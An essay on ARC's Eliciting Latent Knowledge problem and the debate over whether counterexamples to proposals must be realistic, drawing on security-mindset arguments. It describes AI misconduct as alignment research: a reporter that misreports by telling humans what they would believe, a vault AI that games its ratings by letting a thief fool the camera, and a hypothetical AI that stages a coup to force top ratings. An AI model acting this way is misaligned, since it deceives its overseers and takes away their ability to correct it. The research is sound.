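# Must Counterexamples to Latent Knowledge Proposals Be Realistic?

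## What latent knowledge proposals are, and how one is refuted

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. A model trained on large amounts of data may hold information that the people relying on it lack and cannot check. The problem is to find a training method that gets such a model to truthfully report what it knows, even in those cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the problem under this name for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). They credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, with a much earlier interest in nearly the same problem.

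ARC tests proposed solutions without training a network. One person proposes a training method, and another describes a hypothetical situation in which it would fail. A single consistent description is enough to reject the method, however improbable the situation. Some critics hold that only failures that real training would plausibly produce should count. Others doubt that any method could pass ARC's test.

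### The SmartVault

ARC explains the problem through an invented security system, the SmartVault. A building holds a diamond and has a camera and many sensors and movable devices. Together these are too complicated for the owners to operate, so they build an AI to do it.

The core of the system is a neural network called the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owners train it by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. A loss function scores how far the predictions fall from what happened. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would alter that score, shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The resulting network predicts well, but nobody wrote its internal steps, and training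 it doesn't require anyone to understand them.

Humans then watch predicted videos and rate them. Another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure compares possible action sequences and runs the one whose predicted video scores best.

The ratings depend only on the video. One action sequence might keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and feeds the camera a false picture. If the two predicted videos look alike, they get the same rating. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for lay readers, Scott Alexander has the thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. He stresses that the thief need not outwit the AI, because training favours whatever gets good ratings, and cooperating with the thief may get better ratings than stopping him. Extra cameras would help for a while, but ARC expects them to fail against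 sufficiently sophisticated plans. It also dislikes an arrangement in which owners keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The predictor, however, correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has left with it, so its computation must contain information about the tampering. ARC calls such information the model's latent knowledge. If the owners could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer drawn from that computation, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

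ARC attaches a second output to the network, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. An ELK proposal is a recipe for training the reporter. The recipe must be competitive, meaning it takes only a little more computation than training the same model without a reporter, and the model must still predict about as well. The central requirement is that the model should never give an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

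### One round of the game

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for cases in which they fail. A round has five steps, and the simplest strategy, which they call the baseline, illustrates each one.

In step 1 the builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, because humans can label those reliably but not the hard ones. A weak AI would run the vault, so that any tampering it attempts is obvious on the video, and the builder would train the reporter on the humans' answers. The builder hopes that a reporter which answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

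In step 2 the breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical description of how the predictor and the humans reason. Most facts about the hypothetical world are irrelevant and the breaker leaves them out. ARC's usual test case gives both parties a Bayes net. This is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable (the position of the diamond, the voltage on a wire) and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node carries a probability for each of its values given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of the world:

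P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the other nodes' values. The predictor fixes the early footage and the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later footage. The humans have a different net. They fix the early and later footage and the actions, infer what happened, and answer questions from the relevant nodes.

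In step 3 the builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in this test case. ARC calls it the direct translator, and it maps the predictor's nodes onto the human ones. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the humans have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human node to match, so its answer reflects the predictor's own conclusions in human terms.

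In step 4, the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. Here it is the human simulator, which takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It then runs the humans' own inference on them and outputs what a human who saw them would believe.

The training data do not distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. Write h(x, q) for the answer a human gives to question q in situation x, and t(x, q) for the answer that follows from the predictor's knowledge. The label is h(x, q), which the human simulator outputs by construction, while the direct translator outputs t(x, q). The builder chose training situations in which humans could see everything that mattered, so h and t are equal on all of them. Both reporters therefore reach the same loss, and training on these data by gradient descent does not favor either one. A labelling mistake gives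 the simulator a lower loss than the translator, because the simulator copies the mistake. ARC mostly sets such mistakes aside, arguing that there are plausible ways to reduce them and that the two reporters tie even when the labels are perfect.

The human simulator and the direct translator can give different answers outside the training data. An appendix to the ARC report gives a numerical example, in which an innocuous-looking feature of an action sequence, such as repeated access to one place in the computer's memory, helps corrupt the camera. When this feature is present, the predictor assigns a 49 per cent chance to tampering and a 1 per cent chance to a successful defence. The humans notice the feature but don't understand its significance, and put both chances at 1 per cent. If the predicted video then shows the diamond in place, the human simulator makes the inference the humans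 would and treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely, while the direct translator gives odds of 49 to 1 in favour of tampering.

In step 5 the builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder can demand more detail, point out an inconsistency, or argue that the strategy would produce the direct translator after all. The builder has no such argument for the baseline, because ARC does not know which reporter gradient descent would find and counts the mere possibility of the wrong one against the strategy. The breaker wins, and play returns to step 1 with a new strategy. If the builder had won, play would have returned to step 2 for a new counterexample. ARC often lets the builder revise the desired reporter first, for instance by using a technique from the breaker's bad one.

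The strategies become more sophisticated in a second round. A trusted human now operates the vault, tries to fool other humans, and labels the results. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer will give wrong answers in training and be penalized. The breaker replies with a better simulator, which makes the best inference it can from everything humans know and in effect checks all hundred. This reporter passes training but fails once the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

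The builder next proposes having AI assistants help humans learn such facts. The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any research process humans could follow, so the assistants would use up a competitive compute budget before humans learned it. ARC concedes in a footnote that this is only superficially plausible. In step 5, a builder could legitimately respond by showing that groups of humans doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn. But ARC also notes that if the breaker simply answers "no" each time the builder asks whether humans could have learned some fact by some route, it would be hard to show that the breaker is wrong. Once the breaker has a coherent story, the burden of proof is on the builder.

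Rounds of this kind led ARC to ontology mismatch, a difference between the predictor's concepts and human ones, which it regards as a core difficulty. An AI might represent the world as atoms where humans see solid objects, or in some messier form that humans have no words for. ARC's later strategies penalise internal features of the reporter that are typical of the human simulator, but the breaker has counterexamples to those too.

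### What counts as a counterexample

The breaker's failure has to be a clear one, and Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for it.

The model must understand the question, and it counts as understanding if it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.

The answer must be unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question is about something concrete that a human can easily grasp, even if the events leading up to it are beyond human understanding, and that the case is not borderline. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is clearly robbery. Replacing its atoms one at a time over many years with new carbon atoms is a borderline case, so a wrong answer about it would not help the breaker. A case in which humans blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, while the AI understands viruses would not help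 either, because the human concept is too crude for the question to have a clearly right answer.

The model must also know that its answer is wrong. The strongest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but it lists some criteria. Among them, some feature of the model's computation should correlate robustly with the fact, and that correlation should be part of why the model predicts well. Ultimately, people judge whether the model knows. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, an ARC researcher argued that the definitions are good enough for judging a particular counterexample, and that every strategy so far has failed in cases where nobody would dispute the verdict. The researcher added that precise definitions might still help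 solve the problem.

The human simulator meets all three conditions. The diamond is plainly gone, the model can talk about diamonds and rooms, and it predicted the swap in order to predict the footage.

ARC's test is demanding, but it does not admit every conceivable counterexample. The Bayes net case counts because it is logically consistent and physically possible, so a strategy must survive it "regardless of how likely that is". A story that contradicts known facts is excluded. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes imagining an AI that learns to model the world atom by atom and predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms. He rejected this story because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a situation that includes the computer itself. He kept a weaker version, in which the AI reasons partly in rough high-level terms but still in concepts alien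 to humans, because it raised the same difficulty without the contradiction.

ARC's assumptions about training rule out other counterexamples. A counterexample cannot rely on a model too weak to use natural language, or on a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana". ARC expects ordinary regularisation, which can push a model towards simpler solutions during training, to prevent oddities like the second. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set the rules for a contest with awards of $5,000 to $50,000, lists nine features of the world that had defeated earlier strategies. In one, the predictor foresees tampering that looks innocent to humans; in another, no later action reveals that anything is wrong. An entry had to work in a situation with all nine features at once, or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another.

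### Three standards, as sets of worlds

Let a world w be a description of how the predictor reasons, how the humans reason, and which reporter training selects. For a strategy S, let F(S, w) equal 1 if S produces a reporter in w that meets the three conditions for failure, and 0 otherwise. A standard of proof specifies the set of worlds for which F must be 0, and the dispute over this method can be understood as a dispute about which worlds belong in that set.

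ARC uses the strict standard, which requires F(S, w) = 0 for every world w in W, the set of all worlds consistent with logic, known facts and any assumptions stated in advance. A single world in W where S fails is enough to reject S.

The realistic standard requires F(S, w) = 0 only for the worlds in W whose models gradient descent would plausibly produce. No one knows exactly which worlds these are. To refute a proposal, a breaker must now give some reason to think that training would produce the model in the counterexample, in addition to a coherent story.

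Intermediate standards come in two forms. One names a restricted class of worlds, smaller than W but specified in advance, and demands success in all of them. The other tolerates some failure. It takes the probability distribution D over the worlds that training produces and requires

Pr[F(S, w) = 1] ≤ ε, with w drawn from D,

for a small stated number ε. Even at ε = 0 this is weaker than the strict standard, because a world that training has no chance of producing can still belong to W if nobody has shown it to be impossible.

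A world in this sense includes a predictor and a reporter, either of which might be unlikely. ARC disregards how improbable the predictor is, but it does consider arguments about which reporter training would produce. The contest rules allow an entrant to explain why a bad reporter is not "a realistic thing for the model to learn", for instance because regularisation disfavours it. But the builder cannot assume a favourable outcome when there is no evidence either way.

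The boundary of W also depends on how generously one reads "consistent with known facts". In the comments on *My research methodology*, a reader proposed a scale of standards for ruling out failures. On the second rung, researchers try hard to find failures and are satisfied if failure does not look like the most likely outcome. On the third, they must be unable to think of any plausible failure, and on the fourth, any failure that is logically and physically possible. The reader placed Christiano on the third rung. Christiano replied that he did not see the third and fourth as very different, that "plausible" covers a spectrum, and that he felt no need to draw the line firmly, since he aimed to push the most plausible remaining failure towards being completely implausible. In the same thread, he described his bar for a failure story as "basically plausible until proven implausible".

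## The case for rejecting a proposal on any consistent counterexample

In ARC's game, a builder cannot defend a strategy by showing that the breaker's counterexample is improbable. ARC adopts this rule because it thinks that researchers cannot yet tell which cases powerful AI will present, and that a method for handling every case may be easier to find than one for handling the likely cases.

### Why ARC plans for the worst case

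Christiano explained the motivation in an earlier essay on his methodology. He worries about "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most ideas for avoiding it depend on detailed facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise to unfamiliar inputs and how this changes with size. Christiano wants a training method that prevents egregious misalignment however those facts turn out.

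ARC is reluctant to wait for evidence partly because a method that works for AI at human level may fail soon afterwards. For example, a method that depends on humans catching the AI's tricks stops working once the AI can outsmart them in the areas that matter, and ARC thinks this could happen very quickly. Researchers may be unable to study the failure beforehand because weaker models do not show it, and the first clear warning may come when the danger is already close. Rapid progress would leave them even less time to develop a replacement.

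This is a good reason to prepare for cases that nobody has yet observed, but it does not fully justify the strict standard. A method could keep working on superhuman AI and still fail on some predictor that no training run would ever produce. To reject the method for that failure, ARC must also assume that researchers cannot currently tell impossible predictors from unfamiliar ones. Critics of the strict standard mostly dispute this assumption rather than the worry about timing.

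The rest of ARC's case is that this standard saves research effort. Christiano points out that thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how the algorithm behaves in practice. Christiano and colleagues claim that they can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They also expect the search for a method that works everywhere to be narrower, if one exists, because so few candidates could qualify.

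The strict standard also lets researchers use simple cases. A strategy that must work everywhere must work on a Bayes net small enough to draw, where a person can follow every step and see which reporter fits the data. If the standard required success only on realistic networks, researchers could learn much less from the drawing, because the builder could always reply that real networks differ from it. ARC's standard does not allow that reply, so ARC can quickly judge a proposal from the drawing.

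Experiments are also limited, in ARC's view, because the failures that worry it involve predictors that understand things humans do not, and the models of 2021 were too weak to show many of these failures. ARC expects models to become strong enough for straightforward experiments only shortly before people urgently need the answers. Christiano adds that a method tested against a very wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working even if nobody foresaw what AI would look like or how fast it would advance.

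ARC also wants a worst-case solution to ELK because the problem is part of its larger plan for "solving alignment in the worst case". The report illustrates the plan with Cakey, an AI that developers train to bake cakes by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for taste. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces people to rate every cake 10. To get Cakey's skills without its goal, ARC would search for instructions that let a human with AI assistants bake equally good cakes. The best instructions may include a world model that no human understands, such as an opaque physics simulation. An ELK solution would translate this model into facts about people and whether they are alive. The human could then use those facts to score predicted futures, and developers could train a new AI on the scores.

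ARC believes that ELK contains much of the difficulty of this plan. The ELK method would have to cope with strange predictors because the plan's search returns whichever world model helps most with the cakes, and the developers cannot choose a familiar one instead.

In ARC's experience, people who expect alignment to go well in practice tend to hold one of two hopes. Some expect ELK to be easy, perhaps because a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. Others think ELK will become a problem only with superintelligent systems. They would train weaker AIs on tasks that people can break into pieces and check, then use those AIs to find a lasting solution. ARC had spoken to nobody who thought both that ELK would be a real problem in practice and that leaving it unsolved would be acceptable. A worst-case solution would remove the need to rely on either hope, which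 ARC expects to matter most if AI progress is fast or humanity's response is uncoordinated.

Rejecting proposals this way is compatible with running experiments. Christiano thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters, so he wants theoretical and applied work to go on in parallel. Even if theory produces a very good algorithm, he expects the applied work to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory did.

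One entrant in ARC's contest remained unconvinced by the case for worst-case work. The entrant preferred to rank proposals by how much each reduces the chance of misalignment, and asked what ARC would do if human-level AI were two years away and ARC still had no worst-case solution. ARC's arguments about speed don't answer that question, because they are about how to search for a method, and the entrant was asking which imperfect method to use if the search runs out of time.

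### The objection that real networks do not reason this way

The breaker's cases involve predictors that do inference in a Bayes net, simulate physics at a low level or deduce conclusions from fixed axioms. Christiano agrees that a neural network would not learn to do these things in practice. Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to be messy: it might rely on simple heuristics and correlations, keep different models for different situations, learn while it runs, or use algorithms that nobody has thought of. Many people therefore doubt that we can learn anything useful about real systems from such simple cases.

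ARC replies that the messy predictor will probably include the simple steps among others. A powerful model is likely to do something like logical deduction, something like Bayesian updating, and some modelling of physics at some level of abstraction. A solution would then have to handle the difficulty in the Bayes net case as well as any that the other parts add. ARC has also tried several other simple cases and found that similar counterexamples apply to all of them.

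ARC's other reply is that a method which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complex reasoning. Nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie, and ARC can describe what the honest reporter would do in that case. ARC therefore argues that it would be strange for a method to work on realistic predictors but fail on a Bayes net. Christiano wrote that he had seen no alignment scheme that works by exploiting complexity. He finds it more plausible that a scheme would handle simple cognition and break on complex cognition, in which case he would start with the simple cases and move on to the complex ones.

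The ELK report, which came out after Christiano's essay, describes a strategy that is nearly an exception. A direct translator is specific to one predictor and produces gibberish if that predictor's concepts change. The human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. ARC therefore considered penalising a reporter for working with many predictors, as well as for its length.

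A small calculation shows how this could favour honesty. Let s be the length of the human simulator in bits and t the length of the direct translator. Suppose the simulator works with N possible predictors and the translator with a much smaller number M. Training picks the reporter with the lower total:

human simulator: s + log₂ N

direct translator: t + log₂ M

The translator can be much longer than the simulator and still have the lower total. The breaker responds with a simulator that contains a description of the intended predictor, checks the actual predictor against it and gives nonsensical answers if they differ. This reporter works with only one predictor, so its second term is zero and its total is s + d, where d is the length of the shortest description of the predictor.

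The result now depends on d. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor models the world as an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. The computation is huge but its description is short, so s + d is small and the dishonest reporter wins. Suppose instead that the predictor is complicated and irregular, with no short description. Then d is about as large as log₂ N, and the self-checking simulator does no better than the plain one. A translator that beats the plain simulator therefore beats both, and the strategy can succeed.

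ARC calls the strategy promising in the "apparently typical" case where the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, and suggests combining it with other penalties to address the full problem. It also concedes that a physics model needs a starting state for its atoms. The predictor must encode which arrangements of atoms are likely, including those that make up people, and this information is complex even if the laws are simple. ARC doubts that this rescues the strategy but does not consider the question completely settled.

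To turn the strategy into an algorithm, ARC had to define what it means for a reporter to "work well" with a predictor and find a way to estimate how many predictors a reporter works with. It proposes a precise algorithm in an appendix, but concedes that none of its strategies work in the worst case. The strategy still weakens the general claim that failure on simple cognition predicts failure on complex cognition. A researcher who followed the strict standard and dropped it at the first counterexample might lose something useful for real networks. ARC avoids part of that loss by keeping failed strategies for use in later ones.

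Redundancy could also make tampering easier to detect. Christiano observes that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have some piece with a desirable property, such as a neuron whose behaviour people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in every piece. That is a problem for methods that need every piece to behave well, but a method for detecting tampering might need only one readable piece, since one reliable sign of tampering is enough to reject a plan. If a network represents the theft of the diamond in fifty places, such a method has fifty chances to find it, compared with one chance in a Bayes net that has a single node for the theft.

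The method would still have to distinguish a record of the theft from a record of what humans will believe about the diamond. A redundant network may hold many copies of both. Redundancy therefore makes the records easier to find, but it doesn't show which one describes what happened, and the human simulator makes that hard to determine.

ARC concedes that messiness could let a method work at larger scales, and illustrates this with numbers it offers as a caricature. Suppose a method works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than 10⁹ parameters. On a realistic messy network, it might keep working up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those parameters would not belong to a single unified model. ARC wants a method that works at any scale, so it sees this thousandfold increase as only delaying the failure. Someone who wanted safety only up to a particular scale could reasonably care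 a great deal about the increase.

### Do humans reason by Bayes nets?

In ARC's usual case, the humans also reason with a Bayes net. A commenter objected that the report defended this simplification for AI but never explained why it was a reasonable model of people.

Cotra, speaking for herself, treated modeling human reasoning as a Bayes net as an extension of the worst-case assumption. People do not reason this way, but it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible that the beings whose values we want to preserve would, and we would not want alignment to fail in that world. She added that a messier account of human reasoning offers nothing that a strategy could obviously exploit.

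The reader objected that a solution for Bayes nets might fail on anything else, whereas a solution to the worst case would work in every case. If humans who reason in messier ways than a Bayes net do not make ELK easier, and might make it harder, then the Bayes net is not the worst case.

Cotra answered that the Bayes net is just the case the breaker has chosen for now. A builder who solves it wins the round, and the breaker may then propose humans who reason differently. She said that in practice Christiano and Xu keep several simple cases in mind, including reasoners who deduce everything from axioms. A colleague thought it very plausible that the breaker would defeat the strategy with a new case. A builder may also use human abilities that the net leaves out, as some of ARC's own strategies do, for instance by having people learn new facts through experiments. A strategy that fails on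 Bayes nets is therefore rejected, while one that succeeds must still be tested on other cases.

Cotra's defence fits awkwardly with the strict standard. Christiano rules out any story that contradicts known facts about the world, and ARC agrees that humans do not reason by Bayes nets. A world in which they did is logically and physically possible, but it contradicts what people know about themselves. The argument from possibility is stronger for predictors, because nobody has yet seen the predictors in question.

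Another reply in the thread avoids this difficulty. An ARC researcher wrote that the team uses the human Bayes net because it is a test case where they can say what a good solution would look like. The researcher believed that the report's arguments carry over to more realistic accounts of human reasoning, and offered to restate any that seemed to depend on the net. If so, the simplification is a convenience, and a critic could rebut this defence by finding a step that works only for Bayes nets. The reader ended the exchange still wary of the model, but had not yet found a specific step to dispute.

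### The comparison with theoretical computer science

Christiano compares his method to the way theorists study algorithms. To show that an algorithm is slow, a theorist looks for an input that makes it slow, without asking how often that input occurs in practice. The search often begins with a vague idea, such as a graph (a network of points and connecting lines) made of two dense clusters with only two lines between them. The theorist tells a story about why the algorithm would struggle on it, then looks for a fix. Christiano sees his own failure stories the same way, as sketches that he could fill in if someone doubted them.

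Theorists usually start with a precise problem, but ELK relies on terms such as "know" that have no formal definition. Christiano compares this to early cryptography, where, as he describes it, researchers told a story about how someone might learn something about your secret. They only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which requires roughly that an encrypted message give an efficient eavesdropper no useful help in working out its contents. Researchers on interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering questions, likewise worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could formalise them.

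Most of theoretical computer science passes through this stage quickly, but alignment has not. Christiano attributes the difference partly to taste, because theorists have become less willing to work on things that are hard to formalise. He also notes that very few people have tried his approach to alignment, so the field may not have spent unusually long on it.

He concedes that nobody can make a story about the world fully precise, because too much is happening in it, whereas a theorist can list every point and line of a graph. He accepts that theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. But he thinks the difference is usually one of degree, because theorists seldom write out the whole graph either, and a failure story can be precise in the parts that matter. For example, if a predictor reasons by deduction, the breaker can specify its formal language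 and the order in which it searches for proofs.

Christiano and colleagues similarly require that their counterexamples could be made precise, though they leave most details vague, as a mathematician leaves a proof informal in the expectation that someone could formalise it. If they try to sharpen a counterexample and cannot, they take this as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too far. One appendix is more precise than usual, with a predictor based on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. They say their method plays the role that proof plays in theoretical fields and experiment plays in empirical ones. They relate it to an approach that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in 2015, but they are more open to odd counterexamples and do not claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method.

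The comparison works better for rejecting methods than for accepting them. One well-specified graph on which an algorithm is slow disproves the claim that it is always fast, and one coherent failure story can similarly rule out an ELK strategy. But a theorist can also prove that an algorithm is fast on every graph, whereas ARC has no comparable proof covering every possible predictor, and Christiano does not expect one. At best, he foresees convincing arguments and some years of failing to find a plausible failure story, after which experiments could still turn up surprises. A strategy that survived the game would therefore have much weaker support than a theorem, even though one counterexample is enough to reject either.

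Christiano also draws encouragement from mathematics and theoretical computer science. He finds that problems in these fields surprisingly often end either in a solution or in a clear picture of why there is none. Even for P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, researchers have partial results about why a proof is hard to find. In his essay, he put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, disagreeing with readers who thought the task impossible. He wrote that the 50 per cent figure comes largely from optimistic intuitions. In the ELK report, he gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would change the picture.

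### What the method yields without a solution

ARC names two acceptable outcomes for the game. One is a strategy that works on paper and is ready for testing, and the other is a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Christiano regards the second as a kind of victory too, because a simple situation in which misalignment seemed unavoidable would show what causes it and which extra facts about the world any successful method would have to rely on.

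ARC at first suspected that the core of the problem was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. After trying several strategies, it thought that some could handle the simplest version of this counterexample. By the end of 2021, it was no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty, and thought that if there was one, nobody had described a case that cleanly captured it.

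Christiano and colleagues also expect the defeated strategies to be useful. A counterexample describes the conditions under which a strategy would break, so developers can use it to decide what to measure. One strategy penalises the reporter for the computation it uses. The human simulator must reason through the human Bayes net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The breaker replies that the inference needed in training may be easy. The simulator's computation then stays fixed as the predictor grows, and the translator's can rise past it, perhaps once the predictor has 10¹³ nodes to search. ARC could not rule out a cleverly chosen dataset with questions hard enough for the penalty to keep favouring the translator. A developer who used this penalty would therefore want to know how hard the training questions are for a simulator,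 and how quickly the translator's computation grows with the size of the predictor.

Christiano expects measurements of this kind to matter even for a strategy that has no known counterexample. Researchers might show on paper that aligned training costs more than ordinary training by some bounded factor, but it matters greatly whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. He would welcome a scheme that depended on a few clearly defined quantities, because researchers could then study how those quantities change as models grow.

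Researchers who have already thought through the abandoned strategies can also switch to one more quickly if experiments show that an existing method is breaking down. ARC also expects its results to show how far to trust techniques in which AI assistants help people judge other AIs, such as debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Understanding where ELK fails would help ARC say when developers may safely train an AI on the final result of a subtask without checking the steps that led there. Finding a more scalable approach to alignment may become an important job for AI systems. ARC thinks that work done beforehand would help people learn whether the job is feasible and supervise AIs that are good at some parts of it and poor at others.

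## The security argument, and whether training acts as an adversary

ARC defends the strict standard mainly as a quick way to do research while nobody knows what powerful AI will look like. A different defence comes from computer security, where people take very unlikely failures seriously because attackers search for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that anyone building powerful AI should do the same. His argument applies to ELK only if some part of an ELK scheme also searches for such failures.

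### Security mindset

Yudkowsky borrows the term "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm that came with a card for the buyer's address, so the company could mail the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. He observes that engineers usually think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

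Yudkowsky develops the idea in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. Amber asks why security needs its own methods when programmers already try to stop their programs misbehaving. Coral describes a system that reads one kilobyte of input at a time, so that there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the system misbehave. A random input then causes trouble with probability

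10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

If the system were given a billion random inputs a second, it would not fail before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands it may still find one of the bad inputs. Amber concludes that the difficulty comes from facing a clever opponent. Coral thinks this is almost right, but that the "optimization part" matters more than the adversary. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined.

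Coral also distinguishes security mindset from what she calls ordinary paranoia. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines an attack and blocks it, for example by encrypting a file of passwords and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. Coral asks why the programmer shouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. The seventh key would add little, because an attacker who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that lets the computer check a login without letting anyone recover the password directly. The system stays secure even if an attacker reads the file.

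Hashing removes an assumption, that nobody can read the file, from the argument for the system's safety. Coral calls this argument the "safety-story" and wants it to rest on as few assumptions as possible. She suggests writing each one down as a neutral fact and asking whether one really believes it. For example, every password might have at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it about as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses, and no attacker might get more than a trillion guesses. If all 2⁵⁰ passwords are equally likely, an attacker succeeds with probability at most

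10¹² / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100. The limit of a trillion depends on further facts. Coral supposes that the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, and that the attacker gives up within a month and opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these allow about 780 billion guesses. A doubter can check each figure, which is impossible with a mere report that several experts tried to break in and failed.

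Another example in the dialogue is closer to the dispute over realistic counterexamples. Companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control, because they expected replies to go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank statements. The companies could have tried to predict whether anyone would do this, but avoiding the address would have protected them even if they had judged the risk badly. The strict standard is attractive for the same reason. A researcher who uses the realistic standard has to judge correctly which predictors training will produce, while a strategy that works on every predictor does not depend on that judgement.

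Coral would also take an odd counterexample seriously without thinking it likely. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical hole, even if nobody can show how an attacker would use it. Coral thinks such a crash proves that her beliefs about the code are false, so she no longer knows what else the code might do. ARC's human simulator similarly challenges an assumption in the baseline strategy's safety-story, that a reporter which answers easy questions correctly will answer hard ones honestly. The simulator shows that this does not follow, which is worth knowing even for someone who doubts that a real predictor would resemble a Bayes net.

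Yudkowsky's demands differ from ARC's, however. He ends with a rough sketch of a safety-story for AI, in which some settings of a network's weights would produce an AI that works out how to kill its programmers, but gradient descent on a particular loss function reaches only a region of settings that contains no such AI. Yudkowsky considers the sketch far too crude, but it has the form of a claim about what training will produce. Someone who reasons this way could accept a method that fails in some logically possible world, as long as the claim that rules out that world is explicit and well supported.

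In another respect, Yudkowsky asks for more than ARC does. Christiano expects to gain confidence in a strategy partly by failing for years to find a plausible story in which it breaks, while Yudkowsky's Coral wants a positive reason to believe the system is safe. She would also distrust a builder who added a penalty to the loss for each counterexample, since this resembles hiding a third key because somebody found the second.

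A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), extends the argument to any complex system under strong "external or internal optimization pressures". But the argument has limited scope even in security. Coral accepts that developers may reasonably fix bugs as they appear if their software is offline, holds nothing valuable and cannot injure anyone. A commenter on the essay thought that many businesses with valuable data could do the same. Banks lose some money to fraud every year, and they may be right to tolerate it instead of paying for everything their security experts want. The security argument is strongest when a powerful search could find a failure too harmful to tolerate.

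### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks that alignment researchers often conflate several reasons for planning around the worst case. Each reason calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

Security thinking fits best when something is optimising against you. Suppose a misaligned AI proposes actions, and ten smart people check them for hidden dangers. The AI will probably find a harmful action that the people miss. If a critic objects that the action is bizarre, Shlegeris would agree that it is rare among possible actions but reply that a powerful process is selecting for actions like it. The critic must then argue that there is no such selection, that no harmful action exists, or that harmful actions are too hard to find.

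Bad outcomes may also be common without anything searching for them. Some researchers expect training to produce a deceptive AI because they think there are more ways for an AI to be deceptive than to be robustly aligned. If half of the policies that training might find were aligned, developers would have a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned one. A critic who finds the scenario far-fetched disagrees about this proportion, so the reply should address it.

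Cryptographers assume the worst so that their methods work in general. When they invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key, they assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this is usually false, but the assumption is simple to state, and a method that works under it also works when nobody is listening. By the same reasoning, someone can concede that a scenario is surprisingly bad and still want to solve it, because a solution will probably work whatever the facts are. ARC defends the strict standard mostly with arguments of this kind. Shlegeris adds the condition that the assumption must not make the problem impossible, and some of ARC's critics think ELK fails that condition.

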